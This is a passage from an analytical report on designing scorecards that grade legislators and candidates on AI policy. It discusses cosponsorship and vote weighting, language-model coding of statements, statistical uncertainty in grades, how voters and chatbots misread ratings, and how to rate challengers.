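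Cosponsorship is the most popular substitute for votes. It helps a group find champions but does little to rank everyone else. In April 2026, Josh Hawley's pre-deployment disclosure bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had one cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal. By the arithmetic in the previous section, learning that a senator's name is on the bill gives log₂(100/2), or 5.6 bits, while learning that it is missing gives log₂(100/98), or 0.03 bits. A missing name may mean that the senator opposes the bill, prefers a rival one or never heard from the sponsor.

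Having more cosponsors doesn't make a bill more useful for scoring if the bill addresses a different issue. Hawley's GUARD Act had 12 cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, according to Reason. It would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors, and a senator can support that while opposing any duty on frontier developers. Cosponsoring also takes so little effort that members can do it just to get credit.

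The scorer must check which chamber has the bill. American Action Forum's tracker of federal AI bills lists each bill's sponsor, committee, number of cosponsors and "companion" (a matching bill in the other chamber). Senator Mark Warner's Workforce Transparency Act has no companion in that table, so House members had no bill to cosponsor.

Letters vary even more. In June 2026 four House members from both parties wrote to the commerce secretary to ask for the legal basis of new AI export controls. A letter that asks questions commits its signers to very little, and nobody outside the drafting offices knows who else was invited to sign. Some signatures also take almost no effort. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* mentions British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement by email, or in person before their meeting with its staff had started.

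Joint positions are even weaker evidence about individuals. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed putting preemption of state AI laws into the annual defense bill. Any one member might have been in the minority, so a scorecard can mention the announcement but shouldn't give points for it.

Speeches in hearings are hard to interpret, because a member may ask a witness a hostile question just to hear the answer. Any member can make a statement, so statements are the only evidence available for many members, but they can be vague. They are more useful when they promise something that others can check later. Tech Policy Press now tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, and by the end of 2027 it should be possible to see which committee chairs kept theirs.

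The political risk of an action also depends on who takes it. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Republican who signed a safety bill that week probably risked more than a Democrat who signed it. A scorecard can describe that risk in a note, but it should give both members the same points, because readers who see different scores for identical records will reasonably suspect favoritism.

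### How other scorecards fill the gap

Some groups score only votes. The ACLU's *Congressional Scorecard Details Pro- and Anti-Civil Liberties Votes in Congress Since 2025* (2026) covers 12 bills in the House and 7 in the Senate. A federal scorecard on AI that used this method would have no votes to score.

Foreign Policy for America, an advocacy group with 20 issues on its agenda, scores votes whenever possible and turns to cosponsorship when a widely considered bill gets no floor vote (*FP4A Releases Legislative Scorecard for the 118th Congress*, 2025). Heritage Action (2026), a conservative group, makes cosponsorship a regular part of its scorecard, with twelve key votes and eight key cosponsorships. Foreign Policy for America leaves some issues unscored because no measure fits them. AI groups should be willing to do the same, especially on topics such as developer liability, where forcing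 the choice of an item could produce a misleading score.

NSSF, the American firearms industry's trade association, relies much more on bill cosponsorship than on votes. Its *2024 Congressional Report Card* (2024) grades senators on two votes, whether they cosponsored ten bills NSSF supported, and whether they refrained from cosponsoring twenty it opposed. It also considers leadership, statements, letters and committee work, without giving weights for any of them.

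NSSF gives senators credit for not cosponsoring bills it opposes, so a senator who cosponsored nothing would match its position on 20 of the 30 bills. If an AI group that opposes preemption copied this method, it would count every member who hasn't cosponsored a preemption bill as an ally, though most of them have probably never considered the matter. It is better to subtract points for cosponsoring a bad bill and give none for not cosponsoring it. A more useful NSSF practice is to mark newcomers "Incomplete", as it does for five House members who arrived too late to have a sufficient record.

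AJP Action's *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2026) covers 17 pieces of legislation and 18 public letters. Members earn 3 points for cosponsoring legislation, 2 for a floor vote and 1 for signing a letter, and lose the same number of points for actions the group opposes. Missed votes score zero, and senators aren't penalized for not signing letters that were open only to House members. First-term members had about half as many chances to act, so a first-term House member needs 13 points for an A, while a longer-serving House member needs 20.

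AJP Action and Foreign Policy for America thus disagree about whether sponsoring a bill or voting on it is better evidence. AJP Action argues that sponsoring is the strongest action a member can take, and members can do it without waiting for leaders to schedule anything. The argument for votes is that they change the law and that members can't avoid them without an awkward absence. On AI, the cosponsorships so far are probably more informative than the federal votes, because the votes were lopsided. The first close vote on a bill that deals only with frontier AI would change that.

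British groups have an additional reason to look beyond votes, because party whips make MPs of the same party vote alike. The civic technology charity mySociety runs TheyWorkForYou, a website that records what MPs do. Its summaries separate "scoring" votes, which affect the headline on an MP's position, from "informative" ones, which don't. According to mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou*, the site has added a tab for signatures because of whipping. The tab covers open letters, motions to annul regulations, and early day motions, which MPs sign to record a view and the Commons almost never debates.

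### A British scorecard with two sets of criteria

The AI Safety Voter Alliance, a British campaign group, has designed a scorecard that can be used before there are votes to count. Its *Founding Statement* sets early-stage criteria that apply until MPs hold formal divisions on AI safety legislation. After that, mature criteria bring in votes and motions. Candidates get a grade from A to F, or a "?" if there is too little information, and each release comes with a short document on sources.

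The "?" is the best feature of the design, because most candidates have said nothing specific about frontier AI and a low grade would suggest that the alliance knows they are unsympathetic. But the alliance also uses D to F for both opposition and "inadequate engagement". An MP who has never mentioned AI could therefore get either a low grade or a "?", which would give voters very different impressions. The alliance could avoid this by giving a "?" until it has asked the MP a direct question and waited a stated time for an answer, and a distinct mark such as "no reply" if none comes.

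Switching from one set of criteria to the other also needs planning. An MP with an A for supportive statements could drop to a D after one division without having changed their mind. Publishing both grades side by side for one edition would show readers how much of the change came from the new criteria.

Mistakes could matter more on this scorecard than on most, because the alliance also asks voters for a pledge. At the stronger of the pledge's two levels, voters promise to vote, or withhold their vote, as the alliance and its scorecard recommend.

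### Sorting Congress by hand

For a NOTUS database, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of Congress as critical, positive or mixed, relying mainly on their public statements but also on the AI bills they had proposed. She usually rated members critical if they had sponsored a bill to preserve state AI laws or made skeptical remarks, and positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI.

When she emailed members about their labels, ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Democratic offices objected that "critical" was too simple, and she then moved about a dozen Democrats to "mixed," including Dave Min of California. Earlier in the year, Min had told a roundtable that he feared "a revolution" if politicians did not prepare for the effects of AI. His statement in reply to her email praised "tremendous innovation" and also mentioned safety and jobs.

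Some of the apparent difference in party unity in her figures came from which offices complained. In the final version, nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical, with less than 15 percent of each party on the other side. She had sorted 134 Democrats, so nearly 60 percent is about 79 people. Adding back the dozen gives about 91, or 68 percent, close to the positive share among Republicans.

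Offices should be able to correct errors, but Min's reply didn't correct one. He had made the first statement, and his office issued the second just after seeing his label. A group could change a grade based on a vote, a bill or a dated statement made before the grade, and print any later statement beside the grade as the member's response.

The categories are too broad for AI safety. Mathur cites Senator Mike Lee of Utah as an example of a positive member because he argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure, yet he also cosponsored the GUARD Act. Her critical examples include Senator Ron Wyden's warning about privacy. Readers can't tell from any of this whether either senator wants outside audits of frontier models.

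### Sorting Congress with a language model

For *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), Zephaniah Roe had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on three scales. The scales measure how seriously members take artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work), how much they worry about a risk to humanity's survival, and how far competition with China drives their views. The full process costs about $300 to run.

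Roe found no obvious party split in how seriously members take AGI. Existential-risk scores looked mostly like noise, except that Democrats were a majority of the most worried members. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on China.

Roe's list of roughly 20 members of Congress who take AGI seriously shows why the scales need to be separate. It contains ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Roe describes six of the Republicans and one of the Democrats, Elissa Slotkin, as concerned mainly or only with winning the race against China. A safety group that gave points for "taking AGI seriously" would reward several members who may want to build AGI faster.

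The China scale has a design error that is easy to make. Its instructions define three points:

- 0 for a member who doesn't mention China or doesn't think it relevant
- 50 for a member who cites China as one reason among others
- 100 for a member whose only reason is China and who sees a race as a serious concern

A zero can therefore mean that a member rejected the argument or that the search found no mention of it, and those cases need different marks. Roe did leave out 151 members for whom Claude found no substantial quotes. Five months later, Mathur left about 280 unsorted. Their thresholds differed, but the gap suggests that whether a member is left blank depends partly on how thorough the search was.

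Roe also acknowledges that the scores are noisy, that spot checks found at least one minor mistake in a quotation, and that no second model verified the research. A commenter who works in policy raised a more basic concern, that members can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. That is a good reason to keep statements and actions in separate columns.

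### How reliable models are as coders

Results on similar tasks are encouraging for language models that read supplied text and discouraging for models that answer from memory. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models against human coders' measurements of how much eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasized various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4 percent of the time, below the 37.9 percent for always giving the same level.

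Accuracy rose to 95.6 percent when the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt. Since the prompt then contained the answer, this mainly shows that the models could use the scale but had lacked the facts. So asking a model to rate a senator from 0 to 100 from memory is likely to produce a number that looks precise but is based on little evidence. Roe's method of collecting quotes first is much better.

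Language models score some kinds of political text much better than others. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared model scores with human judgments on three sets of American texts. The best prompted models reached a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 is perfect) on how negative campaign ads were and 0.87 on fear in survey answers about immigration. The best result was only 0.66 on distinguishing grandstanding from fact-finding in statements from House committee hearings. Statements about AI at hearings therefore probably need human readers.

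Licht and colleagues also found that models bunch their scores on a few numbers. One model gave most campaign ads either a 1 or an 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. If a group sets the line between a B and a C near such a cluster, a slight change in wording could move dozens of members across it. It usually helps to average all the scores a model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Roe did this with GPT-4o, but Licht and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface usually leaves out the probability of at least one possible score. The missing scores are the less likely ones, so leaving them out probably does little harm.

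Using several models guards against errors specific to one model but not against errors they share. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models place Middle Eastern parties on 21-point scales. The models agreed closely, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86 out of 1. But models trained on overlapping data can agree because they make the same errors, and Gara had not yet checked the scores against independent human raters. In a small pilot, making one model score from cited documents changed the placements more than switching models did.

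When Gara gave two models written definitions of each scale, the average gap between their scores fell from 2.81 points to 2.50, but definitions couldn't settle every disagreement. On whether the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham supports "the regime", five models scored it near −10 and four near +8. Their answers gave the same facts but applied "the regime" to different governments, either the one the group had overthrown or the one it now runs. Models could likewise differ on whether a member who wants federal rules that block state ones "supports AI regulation", so a group should ask about federal duties and preemption separately.

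Narrow questions generally work well. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) describes a method by Le Mens and Gallego in which a model answers many small questions about short pieces of text and the researcher pools the answers. Gara reports that Le Mens and Gallego's estimates correlated above 0.9 with established measures from manifestos and roll calls, and that they advise checking the method again in each new setting. For an AI scorecard, the model would be asked whether each dated quote supports mandatory audits, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. People should code a random sample of the same quotes without seeing the model's answers, and check every quote that would change a grade.

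### One senator under two weighting rules

Suppose a group is rating Helen Marsh, an invented senator. She voted to table an amendment requiring audits of frontier models. She also cosponsored an audit bill and a bill requiring shutdown controls, and later gave a speech calling safety campaigners alarmists. The first rule below uses AJP Action's weights and gives a speech the same weight as a letter. The second treats votes as much stronger evidence than other actions.

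| Item | Direction | Signatures first | Votes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to table the audit amendment | Against | −2 | −6 |
| Cosponsored the audit bill | For | +3 | +2 |
| Cosponsored the shutdown bill | For | +3 | +2 |
| Hostile speech | Against | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | +3 | −3 |

Marsh is a supporter under one rule and an opponent under the other. If a cosponsorship is worth *c*, a vote *v* and a speech *s*, her total is 2*c* − *v* − *s*, which is positive when her two cosponsorships outweigh the vote and the speech together. Dropping the speech gives +4 and −2, so the rules still disagree. The result depends on how much the group values a vote relative to a cosponsorship.

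The vote deserves more weight if the amendment had a real chance of passing, because in that case Marsh helped stop audits she endorsed with her signature. It deserves less if the amendment would have caused the defeat of a larger bill she wanted to pass. The two bills may also overlap. If both require audits, counting them as one item reduces her total under the first rule to zero.

The group should choose its weights before looking up any member's record, then recalculate the scores with a second plausible set of weights. For a member like Marsh, whose total changes sign between the two sets, it is more accurate to write "mixed record" and list the four items than to give either number.

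## How should items be turned into a grade that voters read correctly?

Most scorecards turn items into a percentage, usually the share on which a legislator sided with the group. Two American groups founded in the mid-twentieth century, the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action, did much to establish this format. Charnock reports in *More than a score* that they replaced detailed tables of votes with a single figure for how often a lawmaker voted "right".

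A percentage is easy to compute and check, but it depends heavily on which votes the group chose and how many, so voters can misread it as a measure of how strongly a legislator supports the group's aims. One of the seven Senate items that the ACLU scored for 2025 was the 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. A senator who sided with the ACLU on that vote and opposed it on the other six would still score 14 percent. Each vote also moves a senator's score by 14 points but a House member's by only 8, because the ACLU scored twelve items in the House.

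### When moderates look like extremists

In 1992, the political scientist James Snyder argued that interest-group ratings make legislators look more extreme than they are, an effect he called artificial extremism. According to *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020), his argument rests on the groups' preference for close votes over lopsided ones. A close vote usually divides legislators near the ideological middle of the chamber. If every scored vote does, a legislator just to one side of the middle gets the same score as the most extreme member on that side.

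Suppose nine legislators stand at positions 1 to 9 on a scale from light to strict AI regulation. A group that wants strict rules grades them on three votes, and a legislator sides with the group on a vote when their position is above that vote's cutpoint. The table shows their scores for three different sets of votes.

| Position | All cutpoints between 5 and 6 | Cutpoints at 2.5, 5.5 and 7.5 | Cutpoints at 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 |
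|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When all three cutpoints fall between legislators 5 and 6, those two score 0 and 100 even though they are neighbors on the scale. The three votes together distinguish 20 of the 36 possible pairs of legislators, the same as one vote alone. Spreading out the cutpoints raises that to 30. A second vote with the same cutpoint adds almost nothing, even if the first splits the chamber evenly, so an AI group needs votes on rules of different strictness.

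In the last column, the group scores only votes on its most demanding proposals. This separates its strongest allies from one another but gives everyone else a zero, so legislator 6, who might support disclosure rules, looks the same as legislator 1, who wants no rules at all.

Real ratings show some of this pattern. Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues (1999), in *The R2 = .93*, compared the ADA's scores with those of the American Conservative Union (ACU) from 1971 to 1996. The ACU gave House members 1,031 zeros, but the ADA gave a perfect 100 in only 18.5 percent of those cases. The ADA's scores also varied more among Democrats (a standard deviation of 28.1 points) than among Republicans (18.7 points). The ACU's House scores fit the pattern less well, because they varied slightly more among Democrats, its opponents, than among Republicans.

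In 1982, Linda Fowler studied how interest groups choose the votes they use in ratings. Brunell and colleagues cite her view that groups publish ratings to identify friends and expose enemies, and quote her conclusion that the scores "present a picture of Congress that is quite polarized". Kisaalita adds that, in Fowler's account, groups favor prominent votes, which tilts ratings toward a few issues. Groups also choose very different votes. In 1995, only one of the ADA's 20 Senate votes was also on the ACU's list.

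Kisaalita gives an example from 2017, when the Senate took four votes on its way to confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. The Democrats Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly sided with the Republicans on three of them. The ACU scored only the other one, a party-line vote to change the Senate's rules. Its scores for the year were 0 percent for Heitkamp and Donnelly, 8 percent for Manchin and 48 percent for Susan Collins, the lowest-scoring Republican. On NOMINATE, a scale from −1 to 1 that political scientists compute from the full roll-call record, Manchin is 0.053 from Collins and 0.707 from the most liberal Democrat.

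Kisaalita did not find artificial extremism in the House, though. For each year from 1980 to 2017, she built a benchmark of up to twenty votes, spread across the scale, that sorted members most sharply. The average Democrat and the average Republican were 2.07 units apart on the benchmark but 1.83 apart on the votes chosen by either group. Her benchmark may overstate the real gap, because when parties are disciplined, the votes that sort members most sharply are often party-line votes. Still, her result suggests that artificial extremism depends on which votes a group picks.

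A scorer can check for it by counting how many members score between 20 and 80. If almost none do, but statements and cosponsorships suggest that many members are undecided, the scorecard probably needs items with other cutpoints. Statistical corrections can help when there are many votes. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron 2000) developed an adjustment that brought ratings closer to legislators' preferences in simulations. But no adjustment can separate legislators 6 and 9 in the first set of votes, because their voting records are identical.

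### Comparing scores across years and chambers

Raw scores from two editions of a rating don't reliably show who has improved, because a member can go from 50 to 65 without changing any position if the new votes were easier. *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* (Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, 1999) describes this as the scale shifting and stretching, and corrects for it with an index much like the one used for consumer prices.

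This method treats each year's score as roughly *a* + *b* × position, where *a* is the shift and *b* the stretch. Comparing the scores of members who served in both years gives the conversion between the two scales. If three returning members scored 30, 50 and 70 in the first edition and 55, 65 and 75 in the second, then a second-edition score is 40 plus half the first-edition score. A newcomer who scores 60 in the second edition would have scored (60 − 40) ÷ 0.5, or 40, in the first.

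The same method allows comparisons between the House and the Senate, which vote on different bills. Groseclose and colleagues applied it to the ADA's scores and found that the average member of Congress became much more liberal between 1947 and 1994 and then more conservative. They also tested the unadjusted scores and found that they were not valid for such comparisons.

An AI group probably can't use this correction yet, because the method needs many votes and works best if returning members have not all moved in the same direction. A whole chamber could plausibly become more worried about AI within a year, and the correction could wrongly adjust for that as if the votes had become easier. It is safer to recalculate the old edition with the new formula, print the items side by side and avoid reporting a rise or fall in the total.

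### How little four votes prove

Four votes are far too few to predict how often a senator will side with the group. But if she took the group's side on three of them, her score is 75 percent, and many readers will take this to mean that she will side with the group about three times in four.

Let *p* be the share of similar votes on which she would side with the group in the long run. Nobody knows *p*, so the calculation starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It then asks how well each value explains her record. If *p* were 0.3, she would have about an 8 percent chance of siding with the group on exactly three of four votes. The chance is 42 percent if *p* is 0.75 and 17 percent if it is 0.95. The general formula is

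4*p*³(1 − *p*),

because there are four ways to choose the vote on which she opposed the group.

Each value of *p* becomes more or less plausible in proportion to this chance. The area under the curve from 0 to 1 is one fifth, so multiplying by five gives a curve with a total area of 1. The area to the left of any value is then

5*p*⁴ − 4*p*⁵.

This reaches 2.5 percent at *p* = 0.28 and 97.5 percent at *p* = 0.95, so there is a 95 percent probability that her long-run rate is between 28 and 95 percent.

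More votes narrow the range, but slowly. The last column gives the probability that the senator sides with the group more often than not.

| Record | Score | 95 percent interval | Probability that *p* is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75 | 28–95 | 81 percent |
| 6 of 8 | 75 | 40–93 | 91 percent |
| 15 of 20 | 75 | 53–89 | 99 percent |

On the usual American school scale, 53 is an F and 89 is a B, so even twenty votes are too few to justify a precise letter grade as a forecast.

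Three out of four is a fact about the senator's record, so the interval doesn't apply to her past votes. The calculation treats the votes as independent and equally demanding. If two of them were on nearly the same question, the group has only three pieces of evidence, and the true interval is wider.

Kisaalita found that random samples of 25 roll calls were enough to estimate positions consistent with those from the full record. This is less encouraging for an AI group than it seems, because the samples came from all the business of Congress, where a single left–right scale predicts most votes. An AI group has a handful of votes that it picked itself, on an issue that fits that scale less well.

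The simplest remedy is wider grade bands. With five separate items, a group could use "supports" for a legislator who took its side on four or five, "mixed" for two or three, and "opposes" for none or one. A record of four out of five gives an 89 percent probability that the legislator sides with the group more often than not. Three out of five gives only 66 percent, so "mixed" is a fair description. Donors who need finer distinctions can look at the individual items.

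A group should also set a minimum number of items and print "insufficient evidence" for anyone with fewer. Five is a reasonable minimum, though the choice is a judgment. Dana Ortiz, the invented House member from the first section, had only three items, so under this rule she would have received neither the B nor the C. Many members of Congress would also go ungraded. That may disappoint the group's supporters, but it accurately reflects how little these members have done on frontier AI.

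Groups should grade a member's promises separately from their record. If a group averages the two, a member who promised everything and did nothing gets 50 percent, the same as one who did everything and promised nothing, though a voter would reasonably trust the second member much more. Printing "record: opposes, promises: supports" also shows voters a contradiction that an average would hide.

### Absences and double weights

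Rules that seem administrative can change a grade. Suppose Paul Reyes, another invented House member, could have cast eight scored votes. He voted with the group on five, voted against it on two and missed one.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the missed vote | 5 of 7 | 71 |
| Count the missed vote as wrong | 5 of 8 | 63 |
| Leave out the missed vote, double one where he agreed | 6 of 8 | 75 |
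| Leave out the missed vote, double one where he disagreed | 5 of 8 | 63 |
| Count the missed vote as wrong and double it | 5 of 9 | 56 |

The same record can earn Reyes a C, a D or an F, depending on the scoring rules. Counting absences as wrong discourages members from skipping difficult votes, but it also penalizes members who are ill or on parental leave. Leaving absences out is the fairer default in Congress, and the minimum number of items stops a member who voted only twice from getting a perfect score.

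Kisaalita reports that the ADA and the ACU count abstentions as "nay" votes. An AI group shouldn't copy this rule literally, because if the group opposed a preemption bill, an absent member would get credit for voting no.

Groups double a vote's weight to show that it matters more to them. This is reasonable if they announce it before the vote, but it adds no new evidence about the member. The more unequal the weights, the closer a scorecard comes to grading a single vote. Statisticians measure this effect with the effective number of items, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For seven votes with one doubled, this is 8² ÷ (2² + 6 × 1²), or 6.4. For Ortiz's three items, with weights of 50, 30 and 20, it is 2.6.

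### What voters think a rating means

A well-calculated grade can still mislead voters who don't know what the group issuing it wants. *Heuristic Projection* (Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz, 2023) tested the theory that ratings help even voters who disagree with the group, using real groups and members of Congress, and found little support for it. Under that theory, a voter who wants higher taxes should like a representative less after an anti-tax group gives that representative 100 percent.

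They first asked 3,178 Americans in October 2017 to place interest groups on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Each person placed two groups chosen at random from 45 of those with the largest campaign receipts. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know", and another 15 percent were at the midpoint. Respondents were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. They also tended to assume that groups agreed with them. Liberals most often placed the groups as liberal, moderates as moderate and conservatives as conservative.

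The researchers ran an experiment with 3,958 people in 2018 and repeated it with 3,892 others in 2020. Respondents said how they would vote on eight or nine bills and saw the name and party of their own representative. Some respondents in 2018 and all in 2020 also saw one real rating, in the form "[Interest group] rated [MC name] at [score] (out of 100)". Respondents then guessed how the representative had voted on the bills.

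The ratings hardly improved people's guesses about votes. In 2018, people who saw no rating got 68 percent of the votes right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Seeing a rating from a group that worked on the bill's subject changed accuracy by −0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In 2020, the effect was +1.7 points, almost all of it due to one group, the Human Rights Campaign.

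Ratings changed how much people thought their representative agreed with them. In 2018, people who saw a positive rating instead of a negative one thought their representative shared their view on 0.36 more of the eight or nine bills, on average. In the 2020 experiment, positive ratings also raised support for the representative by about 0.15 standard deviations, even when the group disagreed with the respondent about the issue. Democrats and Republicans differ by about one standard deviation on the same measure, so the effect is modest but large enough to matter in a close race.

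Broockman and colleagues found that respondents overwhelmingly knew that a high rating meant the group usually agreed with the representative. But they didn't know what the group stood for and tended to assume that it shared their own views, which the researchers call heuristic projection. The researchers also suggest that people may simply react to how good 100 out of 100 sounds. An A or a green light could easily have the same effect.

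These were surveys, and the effects may fade or disappear in a real campaign where opponents explain who the group is. Broockman and colleagues leave open how often voters make this mistake outside surveys, and they cite studies in which people drew the right conclusion once they knew more about a group. In a separate project, they showed respondents how their representatives had actually voted and found very large effects on support. People seem to care about their representatives' positions, but a rating alone doesn't tell them what those positions are.

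### What to print beside the grade

AI groups are especially likely to have this problem. Most are new, and voters can't tell from names such as Public First Action and Leading the Future which side the groups are on. A voter who wants strict rules could easily take a high rating from either as good news. Even a clear name may not be enough, since Broockman and colleagues found that mainly people with high political knowledge recognized groups such as Gun Owners of America.

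So the group's position has to appear next to the grade, in words that would let an opponent disagree. "Works for safe and beneficial AI" fails this test because nobody is against it. An invented group's entry for Ortiz could read:

> The Frontier Audit Project wants Congress to require outside safety audits of the most powerful AI systems. Critics say this would slow American companies down. Dana Ortiz voted to remove a clause that would have blocked state AI laws, and signed a letter asking House leaders to schedule AI bills. She has not cosponsored the audit bill. Grade: insufficient evidence (three items).

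The first two sentences let a reader who opposes audits use a good grade as a reason to vote against a candidate. A group that mainly wants to elect its allies may not want to print these sentences, because a vague description gains support from people who would disagree with the group if they knew more about it. But a group that claims to inform voters can't really leave the sentences out.

The votes belong beside the grade because readers will otherwise guess them from the party label. Using a 2006 survey about seven prominent Senate votes, Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, found that politically interested citizens were the most likely to know their senator's position when the senator voted with the party, and the most likely to get it wrong when the senator voted against it. Voters who follow politics closely might therefore be more likely than others to misjudge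 a Republican who supports audits. Comparing the candidate with party colleagues can also help.

The choice between letters, colors, percentages and words matters less than this explanation. A percentage suggests more precision than a few items can support. A letter is familiar to Americans but conveys approval without indicating what for. Colors have the same problem, and some colorblind readers find them hard to tell apart. "Supports mandatory audits" takes more room but is harder to misread. Broockman and colleagues tested only scores out of 100, so their results don't show that words work better than letters, and a group should test its own design.

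One way to test whether voters read a grade correctly is to show the entry to a few hundred people, half of whom oppose the group's aims, and ask what the group wants and whether they now like the legislator more or less. If opponents like the legislator more after seeing a good grade, the explanation isn't working. Asking only the group's members would miss this, because they are right to assume that the group agrees with them.

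### Ratings read through chatbots

Some voters will never see the page a group designs. *Who should I vote for?*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes voters who photographed their ballots and asked Claude or ChatGPT about the candidates. One Los Angeles voter asked Claude for links to progressive groups, and it directed her to voter guides and described each race. A Georgia voter asked ChatGPT which candidate in his primary was the most libertarian, and it answered only after he told it to use the candidates' voting histories.

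Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that these tools should ideally use a curated and verified database instead of pulling information from across the internet. He thinks the current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in local news and on social media. Some campaign strategists have noticed and now publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. If a group publishes its grades only as an image or a PDF, a chatbot is more likely to use the campaign's version.

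The group should publish the data as plain text and as a downloadable file, with one row for each legislator and item. Each row needs the date, the roll call or bill number, what the legislator did, what the group wanted and a link to the official record. Voters can use the links to check the answer, as a Baltimore voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report checked some of Claude's sources before filling out his ballot.

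A chatbot may repeat a grade without its explanation. The voter would then see roughly what respondents saw in the rating experiments, a score from a group they don't know. Each spreadsheet row should therefore state the group's position in a short sentence, even though the repetition looks redundant. The row should also say in words when evidence is missing, because a chatbot or a careless analyst could read a blank or a zero as opposition.

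## How can challengers without a voting record be rated?

Candidates who have never sat in Congress or Parliament have no votes there to score, but they usually leave other evidence. Many have held a different office, and nearly all have a website, speak to journalists and attract donors. A group can also send them questions, though all of these sources can mislead.

| Source | Best use | How it can mislead |
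|---|---|---|
| Record in another office | Seeing what the candidate did when it carried a cost | The office may have had no power over AI developers |
| Campaign website | Finding a position in the candidate's own words | It covers what the campaign wants to talk about |
| Interview | Pressing a candidate who dodges | Rivals get different questions |
| Donors | Seeing who expects to gain from a win | Candidates don't control outside spending |
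| Questionnaire | Asking everyone in a race the same thing | Strong candidates often don't reply |

### Records, websites and interviews

A record in another office is usually the strongest evidence. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reports that he responded by attacking AI industry money in his campaign for the state Senate, and that he plans to keep working on AI policy there. That promise is more credible from him than from someone who has never faced such pressure.

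But a scorer has to allow for what a challenger's office had the power to do. A mayor has probably never dealt with a frontier developer, so an empty record on audits doesn't show where the mayor stands on them. An attorney general enforces laws but doesn't vote on them.

Websites are easier to check, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 scorecard relied on them entirely. In late August, the center reviewed the sites of 30 candidates, including the presidential nominees, their running mates, and Senate candidates in battleground states and open races. A site got a red light if it never mentioned AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific proposal, and green if it had at least one specific proposal.

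Any proposal earned a green light, so a candidate who promised to abolish every rule on AI would have got the same rating as one who promised mandatory audits. The Center stated that it was not approving or disapproving of anyone's position, and it urged voters to call candidates who had red lights. This was a reasonable way to get campaigns to take a position, but many voters will read a green light from a safety group as approval.

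A red rating could be just as misleading. In April 2026, the *Platform and Policies* page of Micah Lasher's campaign had twelve sections, on subjects from housing to foreign policy, but none on AI, even though Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act. A scorer who applied the 2024 test to that page alone could have given him the same color as a candidate who had never thought about AI.

Campaigns are also writing more for their websites, because chatbots read them. In WTOP News' *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits candidates, says that policy positions that used to be short blurbs are becoming far more detailed. A consultant says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates now ask for help upgrading their sites to communicate better with AI. More sites will therefore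 pass a test for "at least one specific proposal", even if the candidates care no more about AI than before. A scorer should judge what the proposal would do and save a dated copy of the page.

Interviews allow follow-up questions. In May 2026, a panel of journalists asked Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. He first answered "Yes", then explained that most rules should be federal (New York Editorial Board, *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*, 2026). When a panelist asked whether states should be able to pass stronger ones, he replied, "In most cases. It depends on the specifics of it." That reply is much more useful than his first answer, and he would probably not have given it on a written form.

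But interviews are hard to compare. A friendly host may never raise preemption, and some candidates don't take part. Jack Schlossberg, one of Bores's rivals for the House seat, did not respond to the panel. A group that interviews candidates should ask all of them the same core questions and publish the full transcripts, so readers can tell whether a candidate dodged a question or was never asked it.

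### What donors can show

Money is the weakest of these sources, because a super PAC can spend millions on a candidate without asking the candidate. At a televised debate in June 2026, Lasher argued that Bores would owe favors to Anthropic and to a cryptocurrency billionaire, both of whom were funding support for him. During a commercial break, viewers saw an ad calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that Think Big, a PAC with AI industry backing, had paid for the ad. AI money was paying for ads on both sides, so a viewer could not have told from it what Bores wanted to do.

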